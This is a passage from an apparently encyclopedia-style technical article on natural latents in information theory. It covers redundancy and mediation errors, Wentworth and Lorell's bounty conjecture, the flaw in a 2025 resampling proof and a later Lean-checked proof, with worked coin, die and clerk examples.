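| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.04 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 5.6 bits |

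After 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin, the bias has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.016. A batch of that size is nearly always enough to identify the right interval of width 0.1, but often not the right one of width 0.01. Narrowing the intervals from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 3.3 bits to the entropy of the latent and almost the same amount to its redundancy error, since the flips provide practically no information about the third decimal place.

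A variable with finitely many values can still have a large error. The exact number of heads in the first batch has only 1,001 possible values, but knowing the second batch still leaves about 6 bits of uncertainty about it. This is because the last digits of the count depend on chance variation in the first batch that the second batch does not share.

Rounding has to be coarse enough to keep the redundancy error low but fine enough to preserve mediation. Reducing the temperature of a gas to "hotter than 50 °C or not", for example, spoils mediation. A different form of the redundancy condition, based on conditional mutual information, does not require the latent to have low entropy given each observable.

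### A thousand rolls of a die

The choice of observables affects the error as much as the choice of precision does. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The rolls are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy depends on how one groups the rolls into observables.

A single roll gives little information about a die's bias. If every possible bias is equally likely beforehand, rolling a six raises the predicted chance of another six only from 1/6 to 2/7. On average, one roll provides about 0.49 bits of information about the bias, far too little to determine it to even one decimal place, so the bias fails strong redundancy badly when each roll is a separate observable.

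Any 999 of the rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. If 170 of the rolls are sixes, the estimated chance of a six is 0.170. Removing one roll changes the estimate to 0.169 if that roll was a six and leaves it at 0.170 otherwise. This shift is much smaller than the sampling error of about 0.012, so the bias, suitably rounded, approximately satisfies weak redundancy.

However, this is a poor basis for the theorem because the error bound that Wentworth and Lorell proved for such cases grows with the number of observables. Each roll that an observer might leave out adds its own error, and the total over a thousand rolls can be large even when each error is tiny.

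Coin flips give a simple example of the problem. Let Λ be the majority result of 1,000 flips, with a tie counting as heads, and let all biases again be equally likely. Someone who has seen 999 of the flips knows Λ unless exactly 499 were heads, in which case the missing flip decides the result. All counts from 0 to 999 are equally likely, so this happens with probability 0.001 and leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty. The error for each missing flip is therefore about 0.001 bits. But the 1,000 errors add up to about 1 bit, which is the entire entropy of Λ, so the resulting bound on H(Λ|bias) would hold even if the bias were unrelated to Λ.

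Wentworth and Lorell address this by treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables. In the coin version, either half leaves about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the overall majority, so the bound on H(Λ|bias) falls from 1 bit to 0.082 bits. Each half has a larger error than a set of 999 flips, but the bound now adds two errors instead of a thousand.

Smaller batches leave more doubt about the majority of all 1,000 flips: about 0.12 bits for a batch of 100 and 0.81 bits for a single flip. Under strong redundancy, the number of batches does not directly affect the bound, because the proof uses only two, but having more batches means fewer flips in each.

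Grouping the rolls into two halves also changes what the latent has to explain. Mediation then requires only that the halves be independent given the latent, and rolls within a half can depend on each other to any degree. This makes no difference for a die with a fixed bias. If each roll also influenced the next, the bias could still be an approximate natural latent over the two halves, even though it would not account for the dependence between neighbouring rolls.

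## When the latent itself contains noise

Let Λ be the block label from the two-block table together with an unrelated die roll. Either observable reveals the block but nothing about the die, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) = log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits for both. Measured by conditional entropy, redundancy fails by the full entropy of the die roll, even though each observable alone gives as much information about Λ as both do together. A second version of the condition, stochastic redundancy, is unaffected by noise of this kind.

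### The stochastic condition

For two observables, stochastic redundancy requires

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε.

Someone who has seen one observable then learns at most ε bits about Λ, on average, from seeing the other. With more than two observables, each one alone must give all but ε bits of the information about Λ that they give jointly. The bound on H(Λ|Xᵢ) is called deterministic redundancy to distinguish it from this condition.

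The stochastic condition also comes from a diagram. In X₁ → X₂ → Λ, the latent depends on X₁ only through X₂, so the diagram represents the product P(X₁) P(X₂|X₁) P(Λ|X₂). The true distribution is P(X₁) P(X₂|X₁) P(Λ|X₁,X₂). The first two factors cancel in the KL divergence, which leaves

Σ P(x₁, x₂, λ) log₂ [ P(λ|x₁, x₂) / P(λ|x₂) ] = H(Λ|X₂) − H(Λ|X₁,X₂) = I(Λ;X₁|X₂).

Swapping X₁ and X₂ gives the other inequality. Together, the redundancy and mediation conditions treat X₁, X₂ and Λ symmetrically, because conditioning on any one of them must make the other two independent.

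Expanding the conditional mutual information gives the relation between the two versions:

H(Λ|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂).

The last term is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing both observables, which is the noise in the latent. It is the same for X₁ and X₂, so the deterministic redundancy error is the stochastic redundancy error plus the noise. The noise cannot be negative, so deterministic redundancy implies stochastic redundancy, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* also notes.

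| Latent | Stochastic error | Noise | Deterministic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block label and die roll | 0 | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Coin behind two clerks' records | 0.211 bits | 0.258 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Exact bias of Carol's coin | about 0.5 bits | infinite | infinite |

In the third row, each clerk errs independently one time in ten. Most of the noise comes from cases where their records disagree, which leaves heads and tails equally likely.

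In the last row, each observable is a batch of 1,000 flips. Seeing a second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of the posterior over the bias and lowers its differential entropy by half a bit. Larger batches do not reduce this half-bit error, since a second million flips also halves the variance left by the first million. But the error is small compared with the 3.9 bits of mutual information between batches of 1,000, whereas the deterministic error is infinite for any batch size.

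### The exact case

When the stochastic error is zero, any two values of X₁ and X₂ that can occur together give the same distribution for Λ, as in the earlier argument about zero probabilities. This distribution is therefore constant on each connected component of the graph of possible pairs. If C is the component label, then

P(Λ|x₁, x₂) = P(Λ|c).

Given C, the observables provide no further information about Λ. Information theorists call this the double Markov property because it follows from the two Markov chains X₁ → X₂ → Λ and X₂ → X₁ → Λ. They usually cite a textbook by Imre Csiszár and János Körner for it.

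A latent with zero stochastic redundancy error can be the component label, the label plus unrelated noise, or a blurred version of the label. For example, if Λ reports the block in the two-block table but is wrong one time in ten, it satisfies stochastic redundancy exactly. But it is not a mediator, because the observables still share 0.469 bits of information given Λ.

If Λ also mediates exactly, then C does too. The observables are independent given Λ, and they remain independent given both Λ and C because C is a function of X₁. Given C, Λ provides no further information about the observables, so they are also independent given C alone. Therefore, whenever an exact stochastic natural latent exists, the component label is an exact deterministic natural latent.

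### The bounty question

In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate version. They conjectured that if some latent satisfies mediation and stochastic redundancy to within ε, then some latent satisfies mediation and deterministic redundancy to within roughly ε. They would accept an error of 2ε or 3ε, but the bound had to go to zero with ε and also hold when ε was large.

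Deterministic latents have simpler theorems but seem less general, which motivated the conjecture. If it is true, anyone who finds a stochastic natural latent can replace it with a deterministic one and lose little.

An example in the comments shows what such a replacement involves. A bag holds 32 coins, each with a five-bit label from 00000 to 11111. The chance of heads rises in equal steps from 0 for the first coin to 1 for the last. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 200. The label is an exact mediator between the two batches. Its stochastic redundancy error is a little under half a bit, but either batch alone leaves about 1.7 bits of uncertainty about the label, mostly in its last few digits.

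The commenter suggested keeping only the first digit, which indicates whether the coin favours heads or tails. Either batch determines this digit to within about 0.09 bits. Wentworth replied that the digit would be a poor mediator, and a rough calculation confirms this, since the batches still share about 2 bits given the first digit. Keeping three digits is a better compromise, with errors of a little over half a bit for both redundancy and mediation. In this case, discarding the noisy digits gives a deterministic latent almost as good as the original. A general proof would have to show that a suitable cutoff always exists, or find another method.

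Discarding digits doesn't help when the latent has only one digit. Another commenter proposed a possible counterexample of this type, which can be restated using the clerks. Each clerk is still wrong one time in ten, but their errors are correlated. With probability 0.44, the second clerk is right exactly when the first is, and otherwise the second clerk's errors are independent of the first's. The coin then has a mediation error of 0.089 bits and a stochastic redundancy error of 0.091 bits.

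The obvious deterministic candidates have errors more than five times as large: 0.469 bits for the coin itself, 0.472 bits for a copy of either record and 0.529 bits for a constant. The commenter then found a better candidate, whether both records show heads. Seeing tails on one record settles this, and seeing heads leaves only moderate doubt. The redundancy error is 0.236 bits, about 2.6 times the coin's, and the mediation error is only 0.007 bits. The commenter reported ratios above five for similar distributions even with this kind of latent included, but did not prove that no better latent existed for them.

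### The proof of August 2025

Four months after announcing the bounty, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof turns a stochastic latent into a deterministic one in three steps.

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) first resample the latent. For each value of X₂, they draw a new latent Λ′ from P(Λ|X₂). Λ′ depends on X₁ only through X₂, so I(Λ′;X₁|X₂) is exactly zero. They claimed that the other redundancy error, I(Λ′;X₂|X₁), is at most 9ε.

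Next, they replace Λ′ with a Pareto-optimal latent that is at least as good on all three conditions. A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent lowers one of the three errors without raising another. When one redundancy error is zero, minimising a weighted sum of the errors with calculus shows that two values of such a latent imply the same distribution for X₂ if they can both occur with the same value of X₂.

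The last step merges all latent values that imply the same distribution for X₂. This does not increase any error, because distinguishing those values gives no information about the observables. Each value of X₂ is then compatible with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X₂. It contains no noise, so its deterministic redundancy error equals its stochastic one.

In an example from the comments, a bathroom's temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. If both change at nearly the same temperature, the exact temperature is a stochastic natural latent, because it makes the two signs nearly independent and either sign gives nearly all the information about it that the two give together. But neither sign is enough to determine the exact temperature. Wentworth expected merging to leave two values, one for temperatures at which the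 mirror fogs and one for the rest. Either sign nearly determines which value applies.

### Why resampling can fail

The third step is sound, but the resampling claim is false. As a counterexample, suppose a screening test never misses a case of a rare disease, but half of its positive results are false alarms. Let X₁ be whether a person has the disease, X₂ the test result, s the probability of a positive result, and Λ a copy of X₁. A negative test determines Λ, and a positive test leaves both values equally likely, so H(Λ|X₂) = s bits. The other redundancy error and the mediation error are zero.

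Resampling from X₂ replaces the diagnosis with a fair coin toss after each positive test and with "healthy" after each negative one. With probability s/4, a healthy person has a positive test and gets a resampled diagnosis of "diseased". Someone who already knows that the person is healthy can infer from this diagnosis that the test was positive. A positive test is very rare among healthy people, so the inference is worth about log₂(2/s) bits. Adding the smaller terms gives, for small s,

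I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) ≈ s × [ ¼ log₂(1/s) + 0.36 ].

If one test in a million is positive, the new error is about 5.3 times the original error s. If one in a trillion is positive, it is about 10.3 times as large, which exceeds the 9ε bound. The ratio grows without limit as s shrinks, so no constant would work. Wentworth and Lorell assumed that every combination of values has a positive probability, but replacing the zeros here with extremely small probabilities hardly changes the numbers.

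This example refutes the resampling claim but not the conjecture, because the original Λ is already a deterministic natural latent with error of only s.

The mistake was in how the proof used small errors. Wentworth and Lorell first showed that replacing the latent with a constant with probability 1 − p scales all the errors by p, so it would be enough to prove the bound for small errors. In that case, they approximated KL divergence, in nats, by twice the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√P − √Q)². By the triangle inequality, three steps of length at most √(ε/2) cover a distance of at most 3√(ε/2), and doubling the square of that distance gives a bound of 9ε.

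The approximation is accurate only when the ratio of P's probability to Q's is close to 1 for every outcome. Scaling both distributions by the same factor does not change this ratio. If they assign an outcome probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, multiplying both by a millionth makes the KL divergence tiny, but one probability is still 500 times the other.

Jeremy Gillen commented in August 2025 that the scaling step felt like magic and made him suspicious. He and Alfred Harwood later worked through the whole proof, hoping to improve its constant. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) recall finding the flaw after about 20 hours and spending several more days verifying it. Gillen first took the counterexample for a numerical error and spent a day looking for a bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and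 had also dismissed them as numerical errors. Lorell helped strengthen the counterexamples, some of which involved probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and showed that the ratio of errors had no upper limit.

Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved that resampling approximately preserves both redundancy and mediation when error is measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the mean of two distributions' KL divergences from their average. It never exceeds 1 bit, and its square root is a true distance. In the screening example, a rare outcome can therefore add no more than about its own probability to the error. The result did not prove the original conjecture, which measures errors in KL divergence and entropy.

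### Partial results

The simplest deterministic latents give an upper limit on the error in every case. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is H(X₁|X₂). A copy of X₂ has the corresponding error H(X₂|X₁). As Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, points out, some deterministic latent therefore always has an error of at most

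min[ I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁) ].

If the observables are two fair coins that disagree with probability δ, a copy is better than a constant when δ is below about 11% and worse when δ is above that.

Harwood and Gillen hoped to prove the conjecture by showing that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. A commenter showed that this approach cannot work in general. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are random strings of 2k bits whose first k bits are identical and whose remaining bits are independent. All three quantities in the minimum equal k bits, but the shared first half is a natural latent with zero error.

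They made more progress with small tables, where they compared the total error over the three conditions. For binary observables that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, they found the best stochastic latent numerically and obtained an analytical formula for it. They proved that no small change to this latent reduces its total error, but they did not rule out that a completely different latent does better. The largest ratio between the best deterministic total and the best stochastic total was about 1.82. The example of the clerks with correlated errors comes close to this ratio. The coin's three errors add up to 0.271 bits, and a copy of one record has a total error of 0.472 bits, which is 1.74 times as much.

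Searches over other two-by-two tables found no worse ratio, and the largest credible ratios for three-by-three tables were around 1.79. This is fair evidence for small tables but weak evidence for large ones, because the numerical optimiser gets stuck more often as the tables grow. Another approach used the fact that mixing two deterministic latents at random often produces a stochastic one. But the convexity of KL divergence gives only an upper limit on the mixture's redundancy error, and a proof requires a lower limit.

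### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof of the conjecture. He had spent about a month working on it with AI language models and the proof assistant Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a formal proof. For any two observables with finitely many values, the theorem states that some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ K × [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ]

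for every latent Λ, where K is the same constant for all distributions. The original proof gave K = 1771. Contributors later lowered this to 698 and then to 96.

Lorell considered the formal proof unfit for human readers and did not provide a prose version. According to an analysis by the AI model Claude Opus 5, posted by a commenter, the version with K = 698 relies on maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation possible between a function of X₁ and a function of X₂. Lorell hopes a simpler proof with a smaller constant will explain more clearly why the theorem holds.

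The size of K matters in practice. For the clerks with correlated errors, a copy of one record has a total error of 0.472 bits. With K = 96, the theorem would improve on this only if some stochastic latent had a total error below 0.005 bits. With K = 1771, that error would have to be below 0.0003 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggested that the smallest valid K is about 1.84, but a commenter later reported a proof that it is at least 1.948.

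Because Lean checks the reasoning, the main risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Another researcher had already written a formal statement of the conjecture independently and without AI. A short addition to Lorell's files proved that version too, and the proof passed a stricter checker designed to catch cheating. A second reader examined Lorell's statement and definitions and found them correct.

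The theorem limits only the total of the three errors. One commenter hoped for a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and its redundancy error is at most a fixed multiple larger. The analysis by Claude Opus 5 included a counterexample. Let X₁ be a fair coin and X₂ a record of it that is wrong one time in ten. The stochastic latent reports the coin one time in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors total only 0.0047 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is slightly too high to qualify. Every other function of the observables has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits, 100 times the stochastic latent's total. This ratio grows without limit as the reports become rarer.

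Wentworth and Lorell relied on the failed 2025 proof when they limited their paper to deterministic latents. The paper's theorems do not depend on that proof, but their claim that the restriction lost no generality did. The new theorem supports that claim for two observables with finitely many values, although its large constant makes the guarantee weak unless the stochastic errors are very small. Another contributor has since produced a Lean proof for any finite number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The Lean proof covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and the conditions between them.

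## Why a constant satisfies redundancy, and what rules it out

A latent can satisfy the redundancy condition without containing any information about the observables. The simplest case is a constant, such as a variable Λ that always equals 7. An observer knows its value before looking at anything, so

H(Λ|Xᵢ) = H(Λ) = 0 for every i.

A constant such as 7 satisfies the exact form of the condition for any observables, because each function fᵢ can return 7 whatever its input. If X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses, a constant is a perfect redund over them, although they share no information. A constant also satisfies the stochastic version, because no observation can add information about a value that is already certain.

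### Small latents pass too

The constant is the extreme case of a general rule. If Λ is a redund, then so is any function g(Λ), with an error that is no larger:

H(g(Λ)|Xᵢ) ≤ H(Λ|Xᵢ).

Applying a function g to Λ never increases the redundancy error, because anyone who can work out Λ can also work out g(Λ). For the ten-bit string with an occasionally corrupted copy, the whole string has a redundancy error of 0.021 bits, and its first bit alone has an error of about 0.006 bits. A constant keeps no information and has zero error, so a search for the latent with the smallest redundancy error can always return a constant.

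The approximate condition also admits latents that are independent of the observables. H(Λ|Xᵢ) cannot exceed H(Λ), so any latent with entropy at most ε satisfies it.

For example, let Λ record whether some unrelated one-in-a-million event has happened. Λ has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, and its redundancy error is the same because neither observable gives any information about the event. This error is about a thousand times smaller than that of the ten-bit string, even though the corrupted copy determines the string almost perfectly.

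A value of ε therefore means little unless H(Λ) is reported with it. The copy leaves 0.2% of the string's 10 bits of entropy uncertain, whereas all of the rare event's entropy remains uncertain. A commenter on the *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* suggested a similar correction, judging a redund by the fraction of its entropy that the observables share.

### Trivial mediators

Mediation also has trivial solutions, at the opposite extreme from a constant. All the observables together always mediate, and when there are only two, X₁ alone is enough. With two chunks of gas, for example, the complete state of one chunk mediates between them.

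With three or more observables, a single observable may not satisfy mediation. In the secret-sharing example, given the first share, the second determines the third, so X₁ has a mediation error of 2.32 bits. A latent made up of all the observables except one always satisfies mediation, because conditioning on it leaves at most one observable uncertain.

The symmetry between the two conditions is not perfect. Removing information from a redund never increases its error, but adding information to a mediator sometimes does. For two independent coins, a constant mediates exactly, but a latent that records whether the coins match has a mediation error of 1 bit. Adding information taken from a single observable is safe, because

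I(X₁;X₂|Λ,f(X₁)) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, treat the two stochastic redundancy errors and the mediation error as the three coordinates of a point. Each latent gives one point, and together the points define what they call the region of tension. Each of the trivial solutions (a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂) makes two of the coordinates zero. Any two errors can therefore be zero for any pair of observables, so we need all three to tell whether the pair has a natural latent. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the region includes the point where all three are zero.

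They also proved that a small change in the joint distribution moves the region only slightly. In the two-block table, raising one cell's probability from 0 to 0.001 removes the common part. But by their bound, some latent over the altered table still has all three errors below 0.025 bits.

### Why a mediator determines a redund

The two conditions limit a latent from opposite sides, and the theorem that any mediator determines any redund connects the limits. For an approximate mediator Λ over X₁ and X₂ and a redund Λ′ with an error of at most ε, it gives

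H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ mediation error of Λ + 2ε.

Besides the diagram proof that uses the Dangly Bit Lemma, there is a short proof from the definitions of entropy and mutual information. It first splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), since knowing Λ as well can only help, and redundancy limits that to ε. This gives

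H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + ε.

To bound the remaining mutual information, add X₂ to Λ′. This cannot reduce the information about X₁, and the chain rule splits the result in two:

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most H(Λ′|X₂), because the information gained about Λ′ cannot exceed the prior uncertainty about it. The redundancy condition bounds this entropy by ε as well. Adding the bounds gives the theorem.

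The proof uses redundancy once for each observable. Wentworth and Lorell explain the result by saying that both observables contain the information in Λ′, and that any information the observables share must flow through the mediator. The proof makes no assumption about how the two latents are related. With more than two observables, one can choose the pair that gives the tightest bound.

### How much a natural latent must contain

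Treating the constant as the mediator turns the theorem into a limit on redunds. Its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂), and conditioning on it changes nothing, so every redund satisfies

H(Λ′) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) + 2ε.

A redund can therefore hold at most the information that the observables share, plus an allowance for error.

Mediation gives a limit in the other direction. The information that X₂ gives about X₁ is at most what Λ gives about X₁ plus what X₂ adds once Λ is known. Hence I(X₁;X₂) ≤ I(X₁;Λ) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ), and since I(X₁;Λ) is at most H(Λ), a latent with mediation error m must have an entropy of at least I(X₁;X₂) − m. For a natural latent, both limits apply:

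I(X₁;X₂) − m ≤ H(Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) + 2ε.

The left-hand inequality rules out both the constant and the one-in-a-million event whenever the observables share clearly more than m bits. The right-hand inequality rules out the complete state of a chunk of gas, which contains far more information than two chunks share.

If the observables share very little information, a constant passes both tests, as it should. The coins in Lisbon and Osaka have zero mutual information, so a constant is their natural latent. Small values of m and ε are therefore informative only if they are small compared with I(X₁;X₂).

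A constant can also be excluded without requiring mediation. One way is to look for the largest redund. Another, used in partial information decomposition, is to fix a target in advance and count only information about that target.

### The largest redund and the smallest mediator

Suppose that Λ is a natural latent with mediation error m and redundancy error ε. Because Λ is a mediator, it nearly determines every other redund R:

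H(R|Λ) ≤ m + 2 × (redundancy error of R).

Because Λ is also a redund, every other mediator M nearly determines it:

H(Λ|M) ≤ (mediation error of M) + 2ε.

When the errors are zero, Λ is the largest redund, meaning that every other redund is a function of it, and the smallest mediator, meaning that it is a function of every other mediator. In the two-block table, the block label has both properties. The only other redund is a constant, which is a function of the label, and the label is a function of every exact mediator.

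Two approximate natural latents over the same observables must therefore nearly determine each other.

A constant is also a function of every mediator, so having this property is not enough to make a latent natural. The translation guarantee between Alice and Bob would have the same problem. If Alice's latent were a constant, it would be a function of any latent Bob might use, and the translation would be perfect but useless. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this by assuming that Alice's latent is a mediator.

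"Largest" could also mean "highest in entropy". Daniel C, a LessWrong author, compares the two meanings in *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*. They coincide for exact redunds. If Z has the highest entropy of any redund and Y is another redund, the pair (Z, Y) is also a redund, so its entropy cannot exceed H(Z). The pair's entropy equals H(Z) + H(Y|Z), so H(Y|Z) must be zero, which means Z determines Y.

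This argument does not carry over to mediators, because combining two mediators gives a larger variable, not a smaller one. Daniel C proves the corresponding result only for cases where there is a mediator that every other mediator determines. A coin and an imperfect record of it have no such mediator.

### A coin and its record

Let X₁ be the fair coin and X₂ the clerk's record of it, which is wrong one time in ten. X₁ and X₂ form a binary symmetric pair with 0.531 bits of mutual information, but their common part is a constant.

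The table compares six latents. The last column adds I(X₁;Λ) and I(X₂;Λ), and all values are in bits.

| Latent | Entropy | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Sum of mutual informations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Whether coin and record agree | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Whether both show heads | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.007 | 1.517 |
| The coin, X₁ | 1 | 0.469 | 0 | 1.531 |
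| Wyner's hidden coin | 1 | 0.298 | 0 | 1.404 |
| Coin and record together | 1.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 2.000 |

The constant's mediation error and the coin's redundancy error add up to 1 bit, because H(X₁) = I(X₁;X₂) + H(X₁|X₂). As the noise decreases, the coin becomes a better natural latent and the constant a worse one.

A variable recording whether the coin and record agree is worse than a constant in both respects. Neither observable alone gives any information about it, and given its value, each observable determines the other.

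The hidden coin comes from a problem that Aaron Wyner posed in 1975, two years after Gács and Körner's paper. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, describe it as a different question from Gács and Körner's, namely how much information a latent must carry to make the observables independent. For the coin and its record, Wyner's solution is a third fair coin, W. X₁ and X₂ are both noisy copies of W, each wrong 5.28% of the time, independently of the other. The copies then disagree 2 × 0.0528 × 0.9472 = 10% of the time, as required.

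W contains 0.873 bits of information about the pair. This is Wyner's common information, the least that any exact mediator can contain. The Gács–Körner common information is at most the mutual information, which is at most Wyner's common information. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran note that all three are equal when each observable consists of a shared part and a private part, with all the parts independent. For the coin and its record, they are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits respectively.

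The latent that records whether both show heads, which also did well for the clerks with correlated errors, balances its errors better. A little noise can remove its remaining mediation error. If the latent is set to "no" with probability 1/81 when both show heads, the observables become exactly independent given the latent. Its redundancy error then rises from 0.234 to 0.252 bits, and its entropy falls to 0.991 bits.

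This noisy latent has less entropy than W but contains more information about the observables, 0.948 bits against 0.873. Which mediator is smaller therefore depends on whether size is measured by entropy or by this information. No exact mediator here is a function of all the others, because it would have to be a function of both X₁ and X₂, which are themselves mediators, and only constants are functions of both. A natural latent, where one exists, removes this ambiguity because every mediator determines it.

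### Can one sum minimise both errors?

A computer search for a natural latent has to reduce several errors at once. In *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, Daniel C proposes a simpler objective, which is to maximise the sum I(X₁;Λ) + … + I(Xₙ;Λ), and claims that, for a given entropy of the latent, redundancy and mediation errors are both smallest exactly when this sum is largest. Information that several observables share counts several times in the sum, so maximising it favours shared information.

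The redundancy half follows from the definition of mutual information. Adding H(Λ|Xᵢ) = H(Λ) − I(Xᵢ;Λ) over all observables gives

Σ H(Λ|Xᵢ) = n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ).

If H(Λ) is fixed, the total redundancy error falls by exactly as much as the sum rises. This holds whether or not the latent is noisy, but it applies only to the total error, not the worst error. The coin and W each have 1 bit of entropy, and the coin has the larger sum, so its total redundancy error is smaller, at 0.469 bits against 0.596. But the coin's entire error falls on the record, while W's is split evenly across the observables, so W has the smaller worst error.

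The mediation half uses total correlation, which measures all the dependence among a set of variables. *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* (2014) defines it as the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the separate distributions:

TC(X) = D( P(X₁, …, Xₙ) ‖ P(X₁) … P(Xₙ) ).

For two observables, it equals their mutual information. The mediation error is the total correlation that remains given Λ, and the same paper gives an identity for the reduction, which rearranges to

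mediation error = TC(X) + I(X;Λ) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ),

where X stands for all the observables together. If Λ is a function of the observables, then I(X;Λ) = H(Λ). With the entropy fixed, only the last term can vary, so maximising the sum minimises the mediation error exactly.

If Λ contains noise, I(X;Λ) is smaller than H(Λ) by the amount of noise, so fixing H(Λ) no longer fixes I(X;Λ). As a result, a latent can have the smallest possible mediation error without maximising the sum. For example, the coin and W have the same entropy and both mediate exactly, but their sums are 1.531 and 1.404 bits.

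Maximising the sum can also fail to minimise the mediation error. Consider two latents that each equal "yes" 5% of the time. The first is "yes" when the coin shows heads and the record shows tails. The second is "yes" with probability 1/9 when both show heads, and never otherwise. Each has an entropy of 0.286 bits and a sum of 0.104 bits, the largest sum for any two-valued latent with that entropy. But the mediation error is 0.714 bits for the first and 0.487 bits for the second.

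The first latent contains no noise, but its mediation error still exceeds the constant's 0.531 bits, because ruling out one kind of mismatch makes the remaining observations depend on each other more strongly. Daniel C's proof allows any entropy up to a limit k. With k = 0.286, maximising the sum over functions of the pair selects this latent or its mirror image, even though the constant is also allowed and mediates better. The mediation half of the proof therefore requires the entropy to be exactly k.

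The claim does hold with noise in one important case. Since I(X;Λ) is at most k, the identity gives

Σ I(Xᵢ;Λ) ≤ TC(X) + k − mediation error.

If some function of the observables has entropy k and mediates exactly, the largest possible sum is TC(X) + k. Any latent that reaches this maximum, noisy or not, has zero mediation error. For the coin and its record, the coin X₁ is such a function, with k = 1 bit.

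### The trade-off between the errors

Daniel C's second post describes the remaining choice as how much entropy the latent should have. A latent can gain entropy without any redundancy error up to the entropy of the largest exact redund, and can lose entropy without any mediation error down to the entropy of the smallest exact mediator. Between these two limits, reducing one error generally increases the other. In the two-block table, both limits are 1 bit, so there is no range between them. For the coin and its record, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is at most 0.991 bits.

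A LessWrong post, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, quantifies the trade-off for stochastic redundancy. It derives a sum rule that holds for any latent over any two observables:

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

With exact mediation, the last term is zero. The two redundancy errors then sum to the information in the latent beyond what the observables share. This sum is at least Wyner's common information minus the mutual information. For the coin and its record, the minimum is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. W achieves this minimum, with an error of 0.171 bits for each observable.

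The post then works out the full trade-off for two measurements that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, using Sula and Gastpar's 2021 result for the minimum information in a latent with a given mediation error. If the mediation error must be zero, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. As ρ approaches 1, this minimum rises towards half a bit, the same error as for the exact bias of Carol's coin. At ρ = 1, the minimum drops to zero because the measurements are identical and either one can serve as the latent.

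Allowing a small mediation error considerably lowers the minimum redundancy error. At ρ = 0.8, the measurements share 0.737 bits, and exact mediation requires a redundancy error of at least 0.424 bits. Allowing 0.05 bits of mediation error lowers this minimum to 0.258 bits. The best balance makes all three errors about 0.159 bits, and no latent can bring all of them below that.

The post concludes that any concept shared between two noisy views has a minimum error, but for close views this minimum is small compared with the information they share. As ρ approaches 1, the balanced error never exceeds about 0.21 bits, while the mutual information grows without limit. At ρ = 0.99, the measurements share 2.83 bits, and the best latent has errors of about 0.205 bits, or 7% of the shared information.

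## Looking for the largest approximate redund

Asking for the largest redund rules out a constant without using mediation. The component label is always the largest exact redund. In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a reward for a proof that a largest approximate redund also always exists.

### The conjecture

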